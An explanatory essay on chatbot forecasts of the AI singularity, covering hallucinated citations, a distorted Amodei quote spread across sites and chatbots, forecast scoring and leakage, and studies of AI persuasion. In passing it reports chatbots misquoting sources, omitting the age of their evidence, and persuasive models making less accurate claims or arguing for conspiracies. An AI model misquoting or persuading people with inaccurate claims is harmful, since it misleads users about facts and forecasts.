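Some of the false statements models make were never true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen one only once can't work it out from anything else. By their calculation, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. The number of people who answered a little-known survey about AGI is the same kind of fact.

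Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

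"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average. Answering therefore scores better than "I don't know" only when p is above 75%.

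OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ordinary scoring, which counts only right answers, would rank o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

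Some testers have since changed their scoring. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on which a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. This corresponds to a threshold of 50% in the formula above. Only three models scored above zero at its launch, so most gave more wrong answers than right ones. Tests like this can discourage a model from inventing a survey to support its view of 2035, but they can't show whether "perhaps 10%" is a good estimate.

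Citations are especially easy to invent because they have a standard form. A model that has seen thousands of references to AI surveys can combine a likely author, year and median estimate into one that looks normal. Real references can also mislead. In December 2025, Copilot cited Jin and colleagues' paper on S-curves, with the correct title and date, to support a prediction of a singularity before 2040. Jin and colleagues had concluded that a singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future. A reader would have had to check the paper's conclusion, and not just its existence, to find the error.

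### What a web search repairs and what it brings in

Search can make up for a model's knowledge cutoff. It lets the model find the November ARC-AGI-3 scores and link to the pages it used. Tying a statement to evidence that readers can check is called grounding. The model still has to read its sources carefully, because if it repeats a headline about the 100% score without mentioning the adapted setup, it will overestimate AI instead of underestimating it.

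Search results can also be older than they look. *AGI/Singularity*, a page of forecasts that Dilmegani compiles for the research firm AIMultiple, was last updated on 9 November 2026. It includes an interview from October, but the newest model under "Recent achievements" is Claude Opus 4.6, from February. A chatbot that relied on the update date could present a nine-month-old model as the state of the art.

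A chatbot that summarises such a page can leave out the age of the evidence. In December 2025, Grok and Perplexity cited AIMultiple's page, which they dated to that month, for the claim that experts think AGI will probably emerge between 2040 and 2050. The figure comes from Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, a decade before ChatGPT became popular, but neither chatbot mentioned how old the experts' answers were.

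### How a possible date became a countdown

Many websites combined several of these errors in 2025 when they claimed that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected the singularity within months.

Amodei himself, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, wrote about "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He thought it "could come as early as 2026" but saw "ways it could take much longer". He rejected as false the idea that such AI would transform the world within seconds or days, which he called "the Singularity", because cells grow at a fixed speed and clinical trials often take years, however clever the scientist. He expected AI to help build better AI, but thought these limits would make the effect smaller than people might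 imagine.

Amodei's essay still describes enormous change, including the defeat of most diseases within five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. That might well count as a singularity under Clark's definition, a drastic speeding up of science. But a writer who applies that definition to Amodei's forecast should tell the reader.

Amodei's essay gave 2026 only as an early possibility for powerful AI, but not all news reports included his caveat that it could take much longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* included it in the full headline, while Fortune (2025) quoted only the early date. Anthropic also dropped the caveat when it told the US government in March 2025 that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to the essay (Redwood Research, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*).

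In January 2025, Lifeboat Foundation's *Marc Benioff says that from now on CEOs will no longer lead* (2025) quoted Amodei's guess that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all things". Above the quotation, the repost put a line in capitals announcing an "economic singularity" in two to three years, a phrase the quotation doesn't contain. This distortion is harder to spot because Amodei had become more confident himself.

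AIMultiple changed Amodei's statement the most. By May 2025, Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* listed Amodei as someone who "expects singularity by 2026". Amodei had given 2026 as the earliest possible date for powerful AI, but Dilmegani presented it as the latest date for the singularity, which the article treated as another name for AGI.

The same page advertised an analysis of 8,590 predictions. That figure combines 5,288 survey respondents, 3,290 participants in four questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, and 12 well-known individuals. Metaculus is open to the public, and anyone who answered several of the questions may have been counted more than once. Some of the individual entries are also doubtful. A reader commented that the computer scientist Patrick Winston seemed to be joking when he gave an estimate of 20 years, since he had said he would give one only "with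 a knife at my throat". Dilmegani replied, "We should have read the source more carefully." The November 2026 version still lists Winston's date as 2040, with a note that he found it hard to estimate.

Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* then presented the collection to a much larger audience as an analysis of predictions by scientists, AI experts and entrepreneurs. Dilmegani had given 2040 as the estimate from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but the survey's median was 2047, meaning that its combined forecast put half of the probability after that year. Live Science added a new error by reporting that the survey suggested AGI would arrive by 2040 "at the latest".

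Other writers gave the number of months remaining instead of the year. *The Singularity is Coming, The Singularity... Oh, Who Really Knows?* (Kiernan, March 2025) mentioned experts who thought the singularity could come within 12 months, and an undated article in Sustainability Times attributed that view to Anthropic's chief executive. The blog post *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* (intuitivefred888, September 2025) copied a Popular Mechanics article about AIMultiple's analysis. According to the article, Anthropic's chief executive thought the world was on the threshold: "give it about 6 more months or so". By October the magazine was running the same article under the title *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest*.

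The writers seem to have counted down to the start of 2026, the earliest year Amodei had mentioned; he hadn't announced a new date each time. Relative dates also become wrong when people copy them late. Someone who read the blogger's copy in September would have counted forward to March 2026. The article itself reported that the "scientists" in its headline mostly expected AGI around 2040.

### Chatbots citing chatbots

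Chatbots were making the claim by October 2025, when Copilot told Shimabukuro that Amodei and Elon Musk had suggested the singularity could arrive as early as 2026. Grok and Perplexity gave similar accounts, and Perplexity listed AIMultiple among its sources. The replies mention the same people and dates so consistently that Shimabukuro's question may have contained them, in which case the chatbots were partly repeating the question.

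Shimabukuro published the replies in an October article and asked again in December. This time Grok cited the article as a key source for Amodei's view, which meant it was using Copilot's summary as evidence. It credited the article to an unnamed contributor, although Shimabukuro's name was on it. It also apparently altered a sentence of Copilot's that it quoted. The opening is identical, but where Copilot had written about the growth of language models and the scaling of computing, Grok's version has "computational capabilities".

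The misreported date can also affect the chatbots' own forecasts. In October Grok gave 2035 as "a midpoint" between industry leaders' forecasts, which it listed as 2026 to 2029, and an expert consensus around 2045. The midpoint of 2026 and 2045 is mid-2035. If Grok had left out Amodei and Musk and used only the 2029 date, the same method would have given 2037. In December ChatGPT also placed its estimate between the forecasts for 2026–2027 and the surveys. It described its new range, 2034 to 2039, as slightly more conservative than before, although its October estimate had centred on a later date, 2040.

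Repetition makes a false claim look well supported. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 4 that Amodei made this prediction, and that a web page is three times as likely to report it if he did. If five pages report it and each writer checked separately, the odds rise to 3⁵ to 4, a probability of about 98%. If four of the writers copied the fifth, the pages count as one, and the odds are 3 to 4, or about 43%. Search results seldom show who copied whom, but shared mistakes are a useful clue. Two pages that both wrongly give 2040 as the 2023 survey's median probably have a common origin.

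### What a search would find now

By November 2026, Dilmegani had removed the line about the singularity and listed Amodei under AGI, with a date of 2027. The old wording is still on other sites and presumably in models' training text. Live Science's newer article *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* cites "a 2025 study" of more than 8,000 predictions. That study appears to be AIMultiple's web page.

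A model that looks further can find better evidence. In January 2026 an interviewer in Davos asked Amodei whether he still stood by his forecast of 2026 or 2027. He replied that the exact timing was hard to know but that he didn't think it would be "that far off", according to a transcript from Versolexis (2026). The same month, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one to two years away or "considerably further out". In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Altman and Musk thought the singularity had arrived, while Amodei preferred the term "the AI exponential".

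New distortions have also appeared. Founderboat's *Dario Amodei on the 'Country of Geniuses', The End of the Exponential* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, says that Amodei believes in an approaching "intelligence singularity", but does not present the phrase as a quotation. In September he said he expected AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. The headline of Ma's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (2026) changed this to "Something terrifying could happen in a matter of months". Because Clark is also a co-founder of Anthropic, a chatbot could easily recreate the old claim by combining that headline with his statement in October that the singularity was in its early stages.

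*Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), published by TechRadar on 3 December 2026, quotes Amodei's remark that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The remark comes from the passage in which he rejects an overnight singularity. Afifi-Sabet also wrote the 2025 Live Science article. A chatbot might find either article first, and would give quite different impressions of Amodei's views depending on which one it used.

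If a user asks whether Amodei expects the singularity within months, the chatbot should read his essays and interview transcripts rather than rely on summaries. It could then answer that he has rejected the idea of a singularity that transforms the world in days. It could add that he wrote in 2024 that powerful AI might come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and said in January 2026 that a date of 2026 or 2027 wouldn't turn out to be far wrong.

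## Whether models forecast well, and whether a singularity forecast can be tested

A chatbot can get every fact right and still give a poor probability. Researchers can measure how well models forecast on questions that are answered within a few months, and by late 2026 the best AI systems did about as well on these as the best people. Testing whether the same skill works for the singularity is much harder, because a forecast for 2035 gives researchers only one outcome to score, nine years from now.

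### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.1² = 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

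Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% will happen. But such a forecaster can still be useless. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in 100 does. Another forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else 0.5%. If a front-runner wins, one in five of the "10%" events has happened, which looks like poor calibration. Yet the second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, and tells people far more about who will be pope.

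Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. A forecaster who knows only that each event has probability b can expect a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin toss but 0.0475 for a 5% event. Anyone can therefore get a low score on a set of very unlikely events. A comparison is fair only if all forecasters answer the same questions or their scores are adjusted for difficulty.

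### Models against the best human forecasters

*Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a system that Halawi and colleagues built in 2024. It searched the news and reasoned through each question, and its accuracy approached that of a human crowd. Researchers now compare AI with superforecasters and professionals, who are harder to beat than a crowd.

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test of 1,000 questions about events that hadn't happened yet, so no model could have seen the answers. On a sample of 200 questions, expert forecasters clearly beat the best model. The gap then narrowed steadily. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*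 reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

The superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI that keeps improving with human ability at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also says that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

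ForecastBench also gives forecasters a lot of help. Each round now has 500 questions, half from data series such as share prices and half from prediction platforms where people have already bet or voted on the answer. For the platform questions, forecasters see the platform's probability from ten days before the deadline. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, Dominus (2026) calculated what someone would score by repeating that probability. On the index in this table, a perfect forecaster scores 100.

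| Forecaster | Index on platform questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median, from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Repeating the probability shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, with that probability | 68.1 |
| The same models without it | 51.5 |
| Always answering 50% | 50 |

Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than they would have by repeating the probability provided. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of entries tested, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. The superforecasters' score is based on 57 platform questions, the only ones from the 2024 round that have resolved so far.

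Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid some of these problems, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, they had scored −20.03.

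The gap was smaller still in summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team a score of −0.26, far too close to zero to show that either side was better. Individually, people kept a slight lead, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The bots also varied widely in quality. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so the claim that AI forecasts as well as professionals is true only of the best systems.

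People who ask a chatbot about 2035 are not using one of those systems. The bot that won in spring ran several research tools in parallel, asked models the same question repeatedly and combined the answers. Metaculus also enters simple bots, each of which gives one model a news summary and a standard prompt, and none of them reached the top ten that season. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that good surrounding software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. ForecastBench's baseline models, which lack such software, did hardly better than answering "50%" every time on platform questions when they had no human forecast to start from. Many of those runs presumably used older models, but the result is a reason to doubt that a quick chatbot reply is as accurate as a tournament winner's forecast.

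### How answers leak into tests

ForecastBench and Metaculus score forecasts only after the outcomes are known. This is slow, so many researchers instead use backtests, in which a model "forecasts" past events and is supposed to use only information from before they happened. The results often overstate the model's skill because information about the outcomes leaks in.

Search engines are one way that answers leak into backtests. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions with known answers and searched for pages from before each question opened, using the date filters that most backtests rely on. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had an old publication date but newer content, such as a missile database first published in 2017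 that listed launches up to 2023. Other pages were old but had a sidebar with current headlines.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much such leaks help. On 93 questions for which a page revealed the answer, an open OpenAI model had a Brier score of 0.244 without search results and 0.242 with leak-free pages, barely better than always answering 50%. With the leakiest pages, its score improved to 0.108. A researcher who trusted the date filter might have concluded that the model forecast well.

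A model's training text can also leak answers, and telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from after the cutoff. Official cutoff dates don't help much either. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing about a summit that November, but described it when the system prompt gave a later cutoff. They acknowledge that the model may have guessed the date from earlier news.

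A backtest question can also reveal its own answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who already knows whether people will find alien life before 2040 and asks us to predict it. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet be sure of a no. They estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' test had this flaw. A backtest of singularity forecasts could easily have it too. In 2030, someone could score old answers to "Will there be a singularity by 2035?" only if a singularity had already happened.

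### Questions about AI itself

There are few results on how well models forecast AI progress. Metaculus includes AI among its tournament subjects, but its spring report breaks scores down by question format, not subject. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) found that, given two AI systems and a test, models correctly pick the higher-scoring one 77% to 80% of the time. Claude did this almost entirely by recognising the names of existing systems, which can't help with a system that nobody has built.

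People may also find AI harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's combined forecast beat a simple statistical formula by 1.25 points across all questions but by only 0.88 on the AI questions. Those AI questions may just have been more difficult, though.

ForecastBench offers one recent example of people underestimating AI. In October 2025, the institute drew a straight line through past scores and projected that AI would reach parity with superforecasters in late 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster in a February 2026 survey expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. In July 2026, the institute reported that AI had likely reached parity. Parity is not a clear win,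 so the superforecasters may still be right, but the straight-line projection has been more accurate so far.

Even people who admire AI forecasters may reject an unwelcome forecast about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking two commercial systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. The blogger, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, decided that the question lay outside what these systems are good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look". His objection is convenient for him but reasonable. The systems have proved accurate on elections and wars within the next year, but there is much less evidence about how well they forecast long-term changes to a whole society.

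### Why the 2035 question is different

In the same blog post, the blogger asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One AI system gave 7%, another gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could have made the same mistake, and nobody will know until 2040. Companies will have replaced today's chatbots long before 2035, so a score in that year would also come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust them.

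Tournament questions also come with detailed rules for settling them, whereas people can't agree whether the singularity has already started. One solution is to name a judge in advance, but then the forecast is partly about how the judge will rule. Suppose the true chance of a singularity is 10% and the judge has a 5% chance of making the wrong call either way. The chance of a "yes" verdict is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14%, so a perfect forecaster should answer 14% rather than 10%. The gap could be much larger if the definition is vague.

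There are no past singularities to calculate a typical rate from. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, gives very different answers depending on the starting date. If an event hasn't happened in n years, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next nine at 9/(n + 10). Counting from the beginning of farming, about 10,000 years ago, gives 0.09%. Counting from Good's 1962 account of machines designing better machines gives 12%, and counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 64%. Neither the formula nor a good record of forecasting elections can show which starting date is right.

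Some habits that help models in forecasting tournaments might make their singularity forecasts worse. The standard prompt for Metaculus's simple bots tells the model to put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for questions about treaties or car sales. But the singularity is by definition a period of rapid change, so a model that followed this advice would give it a low probability regardless of the evidence.

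Even with a perfect definition and a patient researcher, one outcome would reveal very little. If p is the true probability of an event and q is the stated one, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the same for every forecaster, and the second penalizes a wrong probability. If the true chance of a singularity by 2035 is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% expects a score of 0.09. One who says 5%, half the true figure, expects 0.0925, which is only 0.0025 higher.

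Luck easily hides a difference that small. The forecaster who said 5% scores better by 0.0075 if the singularity doesn't come, and worse by 0.0925 if it does. So the less accurate forecaster has a 90% chance of getting the better score, and in that case someone who said 0% would score best of all.

Telling the two forecasters apart would take hundreds of questions. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.03 per question, so the average difference over n questions has a standard error of 0.03/√n. For the expected difference of 0.0025 to equal two standard errors, n has to be (2 × 0.03 / 0.0025)² = 576. This assumes independent questions, each with a true probability of 10%. Even with that many, the test would identify the better forecaster only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,160 questions.

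Nobody could write 580 independent questions about AI in 2035. Whether AI runs laboratories by then, whether it designs its own successors and whether the economy grows by 20% a year all depend on how fast AI improves. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, n questions give only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a modest correlation of 0.1, 580 questions are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and adding more questions cannot raise that number above ten.

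Paleka and colleagues point out that correlated questions also reward gambling. A forecaster who assumed that one side would win the 2024 US election had a good chance of topping a test full of questions about American politics in 2025. On a test full of AI questions, a model that based its answers on very fast progress might come first or last, depending on whether that one guess was right.

Ten independent questions would still be enough to identify a bad enough forecaster. If the true probability is 10%, nine questions can distinguish a forecaster who says 10% from one who says 50%, again at two standard errors. Testing could therefore eventually identify a chatbot that gives every dramatic claim about AI a 50% chance, but it couldn't show whether 5% or 10% is the better answer for 2035.

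### The record of human experts

Language models are too new to have a long-range forecasting record, but people have been forecasting AI for decades. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000. His forecast would get a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50%. But one question isn't enough to judge a forecaster by, and a singularity forecast has the same limitation.

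In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. She repeated the survey in 2022 with a mostly new group. Alexander checked both sets of answers against what had happened by 2023.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series level | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
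| Answer open-ended questions well | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

The 2016 group did well on the nearer milestones. By Alexander's count, it was too early on six, too late on six, and seldom far off. The 2022 group did badly. Nine milestones had already come earlier than the group predicted and none later, and it gave future dates for some that AI had already reached. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five milestones that the group had placed between four and ten years away. At least eight of the 32 milestones (25%) came so early that the group had given them less than a 10% chance of being reached by then. A well-calibrated group would seldom do so badly, although these milestones are correlated as well.

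The 2016 group looks worse on the last row of the table than it did when Alexander wrote. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that by August 2026 AI was solving important open problems in mathematics. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, mentions this in explaining why he had changed his mind about them. The 2016 researchers were off by about 40 years on one of the milestones closest to what people mean by a singularity.

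Alexander suspects that many experts choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, without modelling how AI will develop. Platt's law, a long-standing joke, is that advanced AI is always about 30 years away. The surveys of human-level AI fit it fairly well. The median was 2040 in 2012–13, 2047 in 2023 and 2050 in 2026, which is 24 to 28 years ahead each time, though the definitions differed. The 2016 survey is an exception, with a median of 2061. Models tend to give 10% as an estimate of existential risk, and this could have a similar origin, since they learned from text that people wrote.

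It would therefore be unfair to dismiss a model's forecast for 2035 on the grounds that models have no proven long-range skill. The surveyed researchers have none either, and newspapers often quote their medians. Researchers could compare models with the survey more directly by training a model only on text from before 2016 and asking it about the same 32 milestones. That would avoid leakage, but the model would have much less training text than current chatbots, and the test would still depend on the same handful of correlated outcomes.

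### What researchers can check before 2035

Logical consistency is the easiest property to check, because researchers don't have to wait to see what happens. The chance of a singularity by 2040 can't be lower than the chance by 2035. If a model's forecasts are 10% for 2035 and 6% for 2040, at least one of them must be wrong by two points or more. Researchers should ask for each forecast in a separate conversation, since a model can easily make its second answer fit the first when both are in the same conversation.

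Paleka and colleagues say that models are "not very consistent", citing their own earlier work on consistency checks, which predates current models. Human experts often fail these checks too. Their median dates for automating every task and every occupation were 77 years apart in the 2016 survey and 69 years apart in the 2023 survey. Consistency checks can disqualify a forecaster, but they can't show that one is accurate, because a consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. A model that gave the singularity a 1% chance by 2035 and 2% by 2040 would pass, and so would one that gave it 60% and 70%.

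Near-term indicators are more informative because events can prove them wrong. For each of five areas, including mathematics and video, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names a task that it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that it gives about a 20% chance. Anyone could ask a chatbot for such estimates every January and score them in December.

Good indicators are hard to choose. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public data on 62 AI systems. Forecasters often project AI's abilities from the computing power used in training, but only seven of the systems had both an estimate of that power and a result from METR's test of how long a task AI can complete. METR also supplied 73% of the quantitative results in the audit, so a flaw in its method would affect most of the evidence.

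Tests also change. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both an old and a new version of its test. Each doubling of task length on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If task length doubled every six months on the old version, it would double about every five months on the new one for the same systems. Someone extrapolating to 2035 would therefore get an earlier date by switching to the newer test. The size of this effect is uncertain because the comparison covers only seven systems, but it would compound over nine years.

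An indicator also has to be relevant to the singularity. Suppose AI is twice as likely to be doing most of the work in a leading AI laboratory by 2028 in a world heading for a singularity by 2035 as in one that isn't. If this happens, a 10% forecast of a singularity by 2035 should rise to about 18%. The outcome in 2028 would test the model's forecast of the indicator, but not the assumption of "twice as likely", which determines the size of that increase.

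Conditional forecasts, which apply only if a stated condition holds, at least make such assumptions explicit. A chatbot could explain its answer for 2035 by giving a 20% chance that AI will do most AI research by 2030, a 40% chance of a singularity by 2035 if it does, and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't. The total is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 10%. A reader who thinks that factories and clinical trials would slow everything down can replace the 40% with a lower figure and recalculate the total.

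Scoring conditional forecasts takes even more data, because a forecast counts only when its condition comes true. If that happens one time in five, telling a 5% chance from a 10% chance takes about 2,900 questions instead of 580. Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about causes. A forecaster might give the singularity a higher chance if governments sign a treaty to slow AI down, only because governments would be more likely to sign one when AI was advancing dangerously fast. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a fatal problem for betting markets on conditional questions, because no payout rule can capture the causal claim people usually have in mind. The blogger suggests asking an AI forecaster about the causal claim directly, but accepts that nobody could grade the answer with certainty.

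In the chatbot's example, readers could see by the end of 2030 whether AI was doing most AI research. The chatbot's forecast for 2035 should then move from 10% to 40% if AI was doing most of it, or to 2.5% if not. If the forecast stayed at 10%, the chatbot's explanation had little to do with it.

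## What published forecasts do to readers, events and later models

Nobody can score a chatbot's forecast for 2035 until then, but people can act on it today. Someone who reads "about 10%" may choose a different degree, sell shares or write to a politician. The answer may also end up on a web page that a developer later uses to train another model.

### How far chatbots move opinions

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults and instructed 19 models to argue for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. Leading models of the time moved opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points compared with a control group. A 200-word written message, which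 is closer to a single chatbot reply, moved them by about 7 points. About two fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Information persuaded people better than psychological techniques. Models told to provide information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A reply about the singularity that is full of survey medians and test scores resembles the most persuasive style in these experiments, even if the figures are wrong.

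A model that someone asks about 2035 has usually not been told to persuade them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied more ordinary conversations of this kind. Most of its 4,088 participants in the US discussed policy proposals with one of six models, while a control group chatted with the models about travel. Of the 65 proposals, 34 concerned how AI chatbots should behave. About 44% of the people who discussed proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On the chatbot proposals, the average participant's answer moved by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that is noise, because people seldom give exactly the same answer twice, and the overall effect was modest compared with that of models trying to persuade. Participants rated GPT-5 below the other models on most measures, such as how accurate and compelling it seemed, but it moved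 opinions about as much as the others did.

This kind of influence can be good for people. Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens had discussed the same proposals with one another and questioned experts. A user who was sure of a singularity by 2030 but becomes less sure after reading what forecasters expect has probably learned something.

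The same openness makes undecided people easy to mislead. In the four studies in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Models could convince people either way, and the researchers afterwards had to correct the false claims that some participants had heard. A warning beforehand offers some protection. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before talking to a persuasive model, and in one study others also read about the model's specific motives. For a singularity forecast, the equivalent might be a reminder that the chatbot's maker sells AI.

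None of these experiments tested forecasts of the singularity, but some evidence suggests that people's estimates of AI risk change easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk that included a two-sided discussion. The median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, and it rose most among people who knew least about the subject. No chatbot took part, and people who choose to attend such a talk may be unusually receptive.

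People don't always change their decisions when they change their opinions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to donate after getting advice from a model, advice from another person or no advice. They found the model more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Someone could likewise accept a chatbot's forecast for 2035 without changing their pension.

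### Forecasting with a model's help

People can also use a chatbot to improve their own forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the dollar's value in roubles and the number of AI papers posted on a large preprint site. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

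The good assistant reduced errors by 24% compared with the control group and the bad one by 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. The good assistant did no better than the bad one largely because of one question, about computing power on the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the reductions were 41% and 29% respectively.

Surprisingly, the bad assistant still helped. When the researchers asked it directly for the number of AI papers, its answer was 322% too high, yet the people who used it were more accurate than the control group, so they evidently didn't just copy its number. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't show why their accuracy improved. The conversation may have made people think for longer, or GPT-4-Turbo may have had more knowledge than the control group's model.

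These results probably don't carry over to forecasts for 2035. Someone who forecasts the rouble five weeks ahead can start from today's exchange rate and notice when a chatbot's answer is absurd. The singularity has no comparable starting point, so a user has little basis for rejecting a probability of 3% or 40%.

### Whether everyone ends up with the same forecast

A crowd's average forecast is often more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, because their mistakes differ and partly cancel out. If everyone takes their forecast from one chatbot, they share its mistake, and averaging can't remove it.

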